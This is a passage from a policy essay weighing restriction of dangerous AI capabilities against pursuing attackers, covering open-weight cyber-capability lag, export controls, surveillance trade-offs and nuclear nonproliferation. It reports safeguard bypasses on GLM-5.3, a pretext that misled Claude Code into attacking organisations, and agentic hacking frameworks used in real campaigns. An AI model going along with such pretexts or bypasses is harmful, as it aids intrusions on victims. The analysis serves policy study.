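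Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag slightly differently, counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December it still led the open-weight models, but the gap had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind at release, so the gap has not narrowed steadily.

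General test scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

For misuse, hacking ability matters more than general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, when the best closed models had already reached 171. Its score falls between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores come from only a few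 tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar result for Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them than short tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

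The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic sells a competing product and has reason to stress the dangers of its rivals' products, but the American and British government tests also show a gap of only months.

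All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model was released or announced. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the time between an ability first existing and being published is longer than the measured lag, although only the company that built the private model can use the extra months unless it tells someone.

### Who can run a downloaded model?

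People can download a model without being able to run it. The AI newsletter Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guesses that a model the size of Mythos might need around a hundred top-end chips, at about $10,000 a day. In that case, far fewer people could run the model than download it. Releasing it would give the best attackers better tools, but would not be like "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

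That was a reasonable objection in April 2026, when the newsletter had to guess the size of a future model. Later measurements weaken it. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they matched. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Renting computing power takes far less money than buying the chips. The rental company could look for signs of misuse, but an attacker with his own hardware would avoid even that check.

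### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation may be one reason for the short lag. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so it doesn't need to steal the stronger model's parameters. This is a problem for any company that keeps a model's parameters private but sells access to it, because a competitor could train on the same answers that customers pay for.

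A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and seem comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. Z.ai has another explanation for GLM-5.3, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. The company says it further trained the base model it had used for GLM-5.2, in longer and more varied task environments. It describes GLM-5.3 as a general coding model, not one built for security work. Anthropic had also kept Mythos Preview from general release, so Z.ai could hardly have collected large numbers of that model's answers, though it could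 have used answers from other models.

Restricting access to a model can hinder competitors from distilling it, but not from developing the same abilities independently. If Z.ai's account is right, models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, which every developer wants to improve. It would then be hard to stop a competitor from developing the dangerous ability without also stopping it from making a better programming assistant.

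### One release is enough

A restriction on publishing a model fails if a single holder publishes it. If each of N holders independently holds back with probability q, the chance that none of them publishes is:

q^N

If each holder has a 95% chance of holding back (q = 0.95), the chance that none publishes is 86% with three holders but only 21% with thirty. To raise that chance to 90% with thirty holders, each holder's chance of publishing would have to fall from 5% to about 0.35%.

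A restriction can fail even if none of the holders is malicious. Suppose publishing a model would do more harm than good, and every company that has it wants to do the right thing but can only estimate the effects. Their estimates will err in either direction, and the model stays private only if even the most optimistic company thinks publication would be harmful. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts more often than it should, because it takes only one member who overestimates the benefits.

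The figure of 0.95 can come from such mistakes alone. If the companies' errors follow a normal distribution and the true net harm is 1.64 standard deviations, each company has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be beneficial. The most optimistic estimate is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high among three companies, which is too small an error to change the decision, but about 2 standard deviations too high among thirty, which is large enough.

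The formula assumes that the holders decide independently. Companies that share evidence will make more similar estimates, and companies under the same government may have to follow the same rule. Suppose the thirty companies were in three countries, and each government had a 95% chance of forbidding publication and could enforce its decision. The chance that nobody publishes would be 86% again, as if there were only three holders. But one government's mistake would let every company in that country publish.

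The risk of publication also accumulates over time. If each holder has a 5% chance of publishing in a given year, the chance that three holders all keep a model private for five years is only 46%. But restraint that would eventually fail can still last for years while there are few holders. The average wait for the first publication is about seven years with three holders, compared with little more than one year with thirty.

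Few developers are near the frontier at present. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. More companies release open-weight models, but the ones closest to the frontier come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese. The second premise is true today despite the small number of developers, because some of those companies publish their models as part of their business. For them, a 5% chance of publishing would be far too low an estimate.

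### After publication

The third premise, that nobody can withdraw a published model, is the most secure. AISI points out that people can share copies and run them on unmonitored private systems. They can also often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Attackers can bypass some models' safeguards without changing the parameters. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times.

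A rule made after a model's weights are published can affect only later models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, earlier alarms about open-weight models, over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, faded. That is a good reason to check each new claim of danger, though the newsletter also describes the risk to computer networks as more tangible than those earlier fears.

### China's change of course

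The fourth premise, that no authority can control all the likely publishers, looked strongest when Chinese companies seemed committed to publishing everything. That began to change late in 2026. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the use abroad of language models that officials judge to be "world-leading". Because anyone in the world can download an open-weight model, banning its export would in effect prohibit publishing it.

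Companies responded before the rule took effect. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its parameters, although Qwen had been one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai had reviewed it for security risks and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The model came out in August, two weeks later than planned.

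These changes affect how to interpret the lag figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the smallest general lag of any current open-weight model, but its developer deliberately weakened the ability that matters most for cyberattacks. Open-weight models could therefore catch up in general ability while falling further behind in hacking. In that case, a restriction on a fixed capability would be working even though the general lag was short.

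How well this works depends on the company's method. Refusal training is easy to undo. Leaving offensive hacking material out of the training data is better, because it leaves no hidden skill to unlock. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, considers this a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says no method can eliminate the risk. Leaving the material out may also be less effective if hacking ability arises from general training in programming, as Z.ai says it did in GLM-5.3.

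The government's proposal is still a draft, and its motives are mixed. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government that restricts exports to keep an advantage might relax the rule to win foreign customers, or give the same tools to its own hackers. But if the goal is to stop terrorists and criminals, the government's motive matters less than whether the parameters become public.

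China's proposal weakens a common argument against restricting open-weight models in the West. Interconnects warns that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would become the centre of the technology. China is the obvious candidate, but it would be unlikely to fill the gap if it withheld its own most dangerous models. The warning is still a strong objection to a general ban on open models, which would give up a great deal of useful work, but it has less force against withholding one dangerous ability that both governments want withheld.

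This is still far from complete control. Other countries could produce a frontier developer, and Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December shows that Chinese law does not cover every company that publishes strong models, whether or not Ergo itself is dangerous. Even so, the number of governments that need to cooperate today is much closer to two than to two hundred.

### What export controls can and cannot do

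Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published parameters, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a material, service or supplier that people need and few parties control. In AI, governments can apply export controls to the chips used for training, private models, or access to models on a company's servers.

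Chip controls are useful mainly for restricting frontier AI development. Toner notes that a leading training cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so controls can realistically reduce the number of organisations able to build one. They cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Eight chips are already enough for some dangerous uses, and for more of them each year as costs fall.

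Since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If Chinese developers had a seventh of the American budget for each model and relied only on costs falling threefold a year, they would be about 1.8 years behind. Most of the measured lags are two to seven months, and the longest is eight to ten. National totals are a poor guide to individual training runs, and companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Still, the comparison suggests that a large advantage in chips gives a much smaller advantage in time, presumably because developers learn from one another's methods and outputs.

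Controls on access can take effect immediately, since a company can switch off its own servers, but they are hard to limit to the people they are meant for. Anthropic shut out everyone to comply with the American order of June 2026, which covered only foreigners. Citizenship is also a poor way to identify likely attackers in an export rule, because some attackers are citizens and nearly all foreigners are harmless.

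Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could check their customers, look for suspicious activity and shut down a model that was causing harm. A few of these companies own a large share of the available computing power. Their measures could reach some people running a published model, which controls on the model itself cannot do, but not people who own enough chips to run it privately.

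Export controls cannot retrieve parameters that are already public. A government could forbid websites to host them, but copies would remain in other countries and on private computers. Export controls therefore help only before publication, or when they restrict something else an attacker still needs.

### Forever and for now

The conclusion of the infeasibility argument is that restriction cannot keep a dangerous ability scarce forever and is not worth attempting. The premises support the first claim fairly well, at least for software. The second does not follow, because a restriction can be worth having even if it only delays the ability's spread.

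Toner accepts the first claim and rejects the second. She thinks trying to keep AI from terrorists permanently would be ineffective and would harm freedom, since officials would have to monitor more and more people as the cost of AI fell. But she supports limited measures to delay an ability becoming widely available, such as keeping the newest models private for some months, as already happens. She calls the time before then an adaptation buffer, which governments and companies can use to prepare.

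Toner also suspects that the two sides are closer than they seem. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors indefinitely. But when she presses other supporters of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent the theft of frontier models and give defenders a head start. Many of them worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Opponents respond as if these supporters were demanding permanent surveillance.

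Restricting release could delay attackers by more than the months that open-weight models now lag behind the leading ones. That lag is short because a few well-funded companies build strong models and then publish them. If those companies withheld the dangerous ones, attackers would have to wait until the models were leaked or stolen, or until a smaller developer built equivalents. A developer with a tenth of the budget would need about two years to catch up if it relied only on falling costs. Distillation and stolen secrets would shorten that, while secrecy about training methods might lengthen it. Most arguments about technology that many actors can build do not yet apply to the most capable general models, although they may already apply to some specialised biological ones.

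Righetti's model gives a rough estimate of how many lives such a difference could save. In his scenario of improved AI without new safeguards, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Delaying that rise by six months would save about 6,000 lives on average, and delaying it by two years would save about 24,000, even if nobody used the time to improve defences. However, the lag in biology could be quite different from the lag in hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

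Delay also becomes harder to sustain over time. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause among developers to work only while few of them have the ability to build the technology. During a long pause, falling costs allow more people to build what the participants are withholding. The governments involved would then have to supervise smaller and smaller amounts of computing power to get the same effect. A rule that covers five companies in its first year might have to cover thousands of businesses in its fifth, and the case for it would be much weaker by then.

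Sometimes a restriction cannot provide any delay. Toner points out that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking. This worry is realistic, since Z.ai says GLM-5.3's large improvement came from further training of a base model it had used before. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could try the same with a model they have already downloaded.

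## Can malicious actors be found and stopped in time?

Once a dangerous ability is public, rules about releasing it no longer help, but the police can still look for people who would misuse it. This leaves honest users mostly alone, but the police would have to stop a mass killing while it was still a plan, when the plotter might have done nothing more suspicious than buy laboratory equipment.

### Deterrence

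Deterrence is the cheapest kind of actor targeting because it works on people the police never meet. In the simplest model, the threat of punishment deters someone if:

chance of capture × penalty > gain from the crime

As in Shavell's examples, if the police catch half as many offenders, the penalty has to be twice as severe to have the same effect.

People who don't fear punishment, such as those willing to die, may still be deterred by the prospect of failure. Righetti compares a person who thinks a biological weapon would take a year and have a 1% chance of working with one who thinks it would take three months and have a 20% chance. The second person's odds per month of effort are 80 times better, and he seems much more likely to try. Anything that makes attacks harder should therefore also reduce the number of attempts, while AI that makes attacks easier should increase it.

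Nobody knows how strong this effect is. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but they went ahead with it.

### How the police learn of a plot

Plotters who need help are easier to find than those who can act alone. A group has to recruit members, and any of them may have second thoughts or confide in a relative who calls the police. Undercover officers can also pose as recruits, or as sellers of something the group lacks.

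In one study that Righetti cites, lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days, or more than five years, after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. Four in five lone attackers stayed free for more than a year, compared with half of the groups. The first act may have been trivial, and Righetti warns that it is unclear how much illegal activity followed. Even so, many lone attackers apparently have time for a long project.

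They do often talk. Righetti collects three estimates of how many:

- One study found that 21% shared some details of the planned attack with others.
- Another found that 26% revealed specific intentions.
- A third found that 76% leaked something.

The definitions probably explain most of the gap. About a quarter of lone attackers disclose a plan, while many more say something that seems alarming in hindsight. A remark helps only if somebody reports it and the police respond. Suppose half of the useful remarks reach the police, and the police stop half of the people reported to them. They would stop 19% of all lone attackers if 76% make a useful remark, but only 6.5% if 26% do.

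Someone patient and skilled enough to make a virus may also be better than most at keeping their plans secret. Righetti similarly reasons that people who succeed at the difficult laboratory work are probably unusually capable, and so more likely than the average novice to get past the other obstacles.

Undercover officers also can't reach an attacker by infiltrating a group if the attacker doesn't belong to one. During the 2010s, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen, and in half of them the attackers were inspired by a movement but had no connection to its members.

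Public records make it hard to tell how often the police stop attackers in time. Only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe, and about a tenth of those in the United States, kill anyone, but policing isn't the only reason, since some attackers never meant to kill and others built faulty bombs. Foiled plots are also missing from the databases, partly because American state and local police don't have to tell the federal government about ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. The public record therefore understates how many plotters there are and how often the police stop them.

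For a catastrophe, catching the attacker before the attack matters more than the chance of catching them eventually. Suppose lone attackers face a constant risk of arrest, and 80% are still free after a year, as in the study of how long they avoid arrest. The police would then stop 20% of those whose project takes a year. If AI shortened the project to three months, the police would stop only about 5%, even if they were just as good at finding attackers.

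### A million false alarms

The police could instead screen everyone. For example, a country of 100 million people, 100 of whom are plotting mass murder, could use a test that flags 99% of the plotters and clears 99% of everyone else.

If a test that is 99% accurate screens 100 million people, 100 of whom are plotters, it will catch about 99 of the plotters. It will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about a million people. A flagged person is about 100 times as likely to be a plotter as someone chosen at random, but plotters are so rare that only about one in 10,000 flagged people is a plotter. This is the base-rate problem, and it would be worse in practice because real methods of predicting violence are much less accurate.

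If each alarm took one working day to investigate, about 4,500 officers could investigate a million alarms in a year. But each officer would encounter a real plotter only about once in 46 years on average, and after clearing thousands of innocent people, might well clear the plotter too.

A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the list to 98 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, and a third would leave 97 plotters and about 100 innocent people. This assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. If the first test wrongly flags a lonely chemistry student with strange political opinions, the second probably will too.

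Tip-offs help because they narrow testing to people who are more likely to be plotters. If one in 100 people reported to the police is a plotter, 10,000 reported people would include 100 plotters. The same test would flag 99 of them and 99 innocent people, so half of the alarms would be real. Checks on customers, such as those some DNA suppliers carry out, have a similar advantage if few innocent people want to buy the product.

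### The trusted insider

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

If Ivins did send the letters, most of the usual warning signs would not have exposed him. He didn't need to buy anthrax, build a laboratory or explain why he was handling a deadly pathogen, because working with it was his job. Even after the attack, the FBI took years to settle on him, despite a nationwide search. Righetti accounts for this problem in his model by assuming that 65% of biology PhDs who could make a virus would get past the other obstacles, compared with 26% of science graduates, partly because PhDs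 can give more convincing reasons for what they order.

Laboratories can narrow the search by vetting and monitoring their own staff, but this doesn't remove the base-rate problem. Righetti counts about 150,000 biology PhDs worldwide with enough money for an attack, and estimates that 0.3 per million would try in a given year, or one person every 22 years. An annual test with 99% accuracy would flag 1,500 innocent people a year, or more than 30,000 for each real attacker. This ratio is worse than in the imaginary country, but 1,500 investigations a year is manageable, and employers already know a good deal about these people.

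The advantage disappears if AI gives the skills to many more people. The same test would flag 200,000 innocent people a year if it were applied to Righetti's 20 million science graduates. The false alarms would outnumber the real attackers by more than 300,000 to one. Most of these graduates also don't work in a laboratory where a colleague might notice something odd.

### What AI companies can see

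AI companies that host their own models can also look for attackers, because users type their plans into the product.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, spent about ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts and warned the victims. The hackers had told the model that they were testing defences for a legitimate security firm.

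Monitoring exposed the campaign, but only after some of the attacks had succeeded. That may be tolerable for espionage, where a late warning still lets victims change their passwords, but a pathogen would keep spreading after the company closed the account. Companies can also report only the misuse they find, so a long list of banned accounts could mean good detection, a lot of misuse or both.

Closing an account stops a hacker only if he can't easily get another. In October and early November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers recorded a large operation to steal the digital keys that customers use to access AI models. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the thieves used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that looked for more keys. Blocking a stolen key cuts off the customer who owns it, and the thief can switch to another stolen key. Identity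 checks can also fail. Another campaign that Amazon recorded used live deepfakes to get past them at cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Beyond the company's reach

Hackers can also choose a model whose owner isn't watching closely. ARTEX is a program that a Chinese developer released in July 2026 to help security teams test their own networks. It divides an objective into small tasks and assigns them to several AI agents (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. If one AI company bans the user, they can connect another company's model.

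In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, its name for a Chinese espionage group, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The group ran it mostly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) notes that the targets included 19 American organisations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, defence and nuclear energy.

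The number of successful attacks is less certain. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed intruders' activity inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a figure of about 140 compromised targets, but this includes cases in which the firm had only moderate confidence. The increase in speed is clearer. A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker working by hand gives up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could give more than 1,500.

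According to an FBI alert of 13 November, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), DeepSeek's models were the most common on the attackers' systems that the FBI analysed. Attackers used them because they were capable, fairly cheap, and had no observable safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. Ding and Anderson add that hackers like being able to run open-weight models on their own machines.

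CrowdStrike's findings do not prove that Vapor Panda did this. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, where the company could in principle watch for misuse and close accounts. A separate campaign that the security firm Kaspersky described in early November is a clearer example. According to Help Net Security, Chinese-speaking hackers attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America with a different program, and the model ran on the server from which they controlled the attack. They broke in by hand and took over the administrators' accounts three to four days after installing their AI-directed software.

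When a hacker runs a model privately, most of the remaining evidence is on the victim's network. Infosecurity Magazine notes that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, leaving defenders little time to respond.

The police can still look for the person behind the attack. Google's researchers have found no evidence of hacking without a human in control, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Hackers also make mistakes. The security firm Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control panels, 1,608 of them open to the public internet. It got into the databases of ten badly configured systems.

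South Korean police have arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations, mostly with the AI hacking tool ARTEX. By then the gang had stolen about 8.2 million records, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The arrests may prevent further thefts, which is how policing normally reduces crime, but they would have come too late if the first attack had been catastrophic.

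Some suspects are also out of reach. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind a separate set of attacks on South Korean banks, which exposed the data of about 67,000 people. The attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code, so the thefts happened even though one of the tools was closely monitored.

### How many would have to fail?

Righetti's model gives an idea of how much better prevention would have to become if AI spread the skills to make a virus. By his estimates, 26% of the science graduates who could make one would get past everything else in their way, and 74% would fail. If the skilled share rose from 1% to 11%, as in his scenario of improved AI, keeping the number of successful attacks the same would require the share who get past the other obstacles to fall to:

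26% ÷ 11 = 2.4%

The obstacles would therefore have to stop 97.6% of skilled graduates instead of 74%. If graduates also became twice as willing to try, as Righetti assumes, the figure would be 98.8%. The same calculation for all three of his groups gives:

| Group | Stopped today | Needed if skill rises | Needed if willingness also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 35% | 67.5% | 84% |
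| Science graduates | 74% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Others | 74% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

Righetti does not expect PhDs to become more willing, so the last figure in their row goes beyond his scenario. His starting values are also very uncertain. He thinks anywhere from 10% to 70% of science graduates could get past the other obstacles. Across that range, the share stopped would have to rise to between 94% and 99%, assuming no change in willingness.

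Few security services achieve a success rate this high. The list Righetti uses contains 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War, and only two injured the target. That means 94% failed, although the list probably leaves out some failed plots. But the Secret Service knows whom to protect. The police would need a higher success rate against people anywhere in the world who could release a virus almost anywhere.

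Most of the 74% who fail today fail at buying the DNA, setting up a sterile laboratory or releasing the virus effectively, not because the police catch them. Righetti rates the difficulty of getting past the police as low to medium. The authorities discovered an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, because it had broken building regulations. They hadn't known that it was a biology laboratory.

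As a rough check on his estimate, Righetti supposes that each of the four obstacles independently stops 30% of people, so about 24% get past them all. If the other three obstacles stayed the same, the police would have to catch 94%, not 30%, of the skilled graduates who reached them to offset an elevenfold rise in skill. If willingness also doubled, they would have to catch 97%.

But the other obstacles might weaken, because the AI in Righetti's scenario also helps with planning. If each of the other three stopped only 10% of people, the police would have to catch 97% even if willingness did not change.

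These figures would keep the risk at today's level, and improvements that fall short of them would still save lives. Raising the share of science graduates stopped from 74% to 87% would halve the number who succeed, whatever their skill. But if AI had made eleven times as many of them capable, more than five times as many would still succeed as today.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would require stopping practically every attack. Whether the police could do that depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can distinguish them from activities people should be free to pursue. Biological attacks are hard to stop because work on a weapon can look much like work on a vaccine, and hacking is hard to stop because it is so fast.

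Nick Bostrom imagines a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI examines the recordings for suspicious movements and objects. If it finds any, an official watches the live video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide people's identities until investigators need them.

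Bostrom supposes the system might eventually cost $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, and he puts the total at less than 1% of world GDP. He thinks the system could save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce the need for courts and prisons.

The system would also solve the problem of privately run AI models, since its cameras could record what users typed. It would handle false alarms better than the test in the imaginary country. It looks for signs that someone is preparing an attack, which are much stronger evidence than a suspicious profile, and it usually responds with a question instead of an arrest.

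Even if the software wrongly flagged each person only once a week, and each alarm took an official five minutes, reviewing the alarms would take about 12 million officials working eight-hour shifts every day. These officials would also be trusted insiders, with far more power than an anthrax researcher. In Bostrom's scenario, people and AI would monitor them.

Governments without such a system might react to a series of attacks by locking people up in advance. Bostrom considers a policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. This could imprison up to about 100 innocent people for every real plotter, and he expects the public would strongly support it after a few cities had been destroyed. The 99% accurate test is far too inaccurate even for this policy, because relying on it would mean imprisoning about 10,000 innocent people for every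 plotter. To reduce that number to 100, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People might also stop saying anything unusual if they believed that everything they said was recorded. Even if the government that built the system meant well, its successors might not.

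Bostrom argues that if states wait to build a surveillance system until somebody discovers a technology dangerous enough to justify it, they might be too late. A reliable system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread online within days. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. But that would create much of the same danger, since a future government would only have to switch it on. Every country would also need a system, because if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one state that refused to watch its citizens would leave everybody else exposed.

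### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Bostrom treats the number of undeterrable people as roughly fixed, at least in the short run. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that oppression may produce many of them. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

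Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments gradually expand surveillance, the surveillance radicalises more people, and governments respond to the greater danger with more surveillance. He would put more effort into preventing totalitarianism and helping people leave violent movements, and he suspects that people whose opposition to tyranny drove them to extremes may be easier to deradicalise. His evidence is scholarly writing about totalitarian societies and a novel. He has no data on how many people surveillance radicalises, or on whether any of them would want to destroy civilisation rather than the government that watches them.

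The effect would have to be very large to defeat a system that worked well. If surveillance stops a share s of plots but multiplies the number of plotters by m, the number of successful attacks changes by a factor of:

m × (1 − s)

A system that stopped 99% of plots would reduce successful attacks unless it multiplied the number of plotters by 100. One that stopped only 20% would increase successful attacks if it raised the number of plotters by more than a quarter.

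Ćirković's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to mediocre surveillance than to Bostrom's nearly perfect version. But a government building the nearly perfect version would spend years with cameras that people already resented and that still missed most plots. During that time, even a modest increase in the number of plotters could leave the public less safe.

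## What have past restrictions on dangerous technology achieved?

The case for restricting technology and the case for pursuing attackers both rest largely on models and thought experiments. But governments have restricted dangerous technologies for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Five cases differ in ways that matter for AI and biotechnology:

| Case | Who could make it | Physical bottleneck | Substitutes | How long the effect lasted | Main costs |
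|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Perhaps a few dozen states | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None as powerful | Over 50 years, with exceptions | Inspections, sanctions, military force |
| Encryption software | Skilled programmers anywhere | None | Foreign and free software | A few years at most | Weaker security, lost sales |
| Methamphetamine | Small laboratories and large gangs | Ingredients from a few large plants | Other ingredients, imports | Usually four months to two years | Burdens on shops and people with colds |
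| Dangerous pathogens | Specialist laboratories | Samples of the organism | Natural sources, unlisted organisms | Unknown | More expensive research |
| Firearms | Many manufacturers | None, and many guns already in circulation | Similar guns, other states | Disputed | Limits on lawful owners |

### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In the early 1960s, American officials feared that more countries would soon get them. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, named eight countries that might have them by 1973 and thought many others might follow as the cost fell. Of the eight, China, India and Israel have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

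The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Most countries promised under it not to acquire such weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian reactors and fuel plants in those countries do not supply a weapons programme. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls the agency extraordinarily successful at this, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. It says the agency helped to reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's, and counts Iran as a success up to then. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so the two governments evidently did not think inspection was enough.

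The treaty's contribution is much harder to judge, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons lose little by signing. Suppose 90 countries out of 100 don't want a bomb and sign, while the other ten stay out and five of them build one. The members would have a perfect record even if the treaty had changed no country's decision. In reality, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. American promises of protection reduced Germany's and Japan's need for nuclear weapons of their own. Supporters of the treaty can reply that some governments hold back only because they believe their neighbours are doing the same, and that inspections make this believable.

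Whichever explanation is right, the scarcity of fissile material helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Producing it takes large plants that inspectors and spies can find, and a state without it can't build a bomb however much its physicists know. The same barrier stops terrorists, who aren't bound by treaties.

### Is AI like nuclear technology?

Leaders of AI companies have suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, raise three objections to the comparison.

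One difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI is far more widely useful. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is as a weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. A general restriction on AI would therefore prevent far more beneficial uses than a restriction on uranium. But this is a weaker objection to restricting one ability that most people never use, such as planning attacks on power grids.

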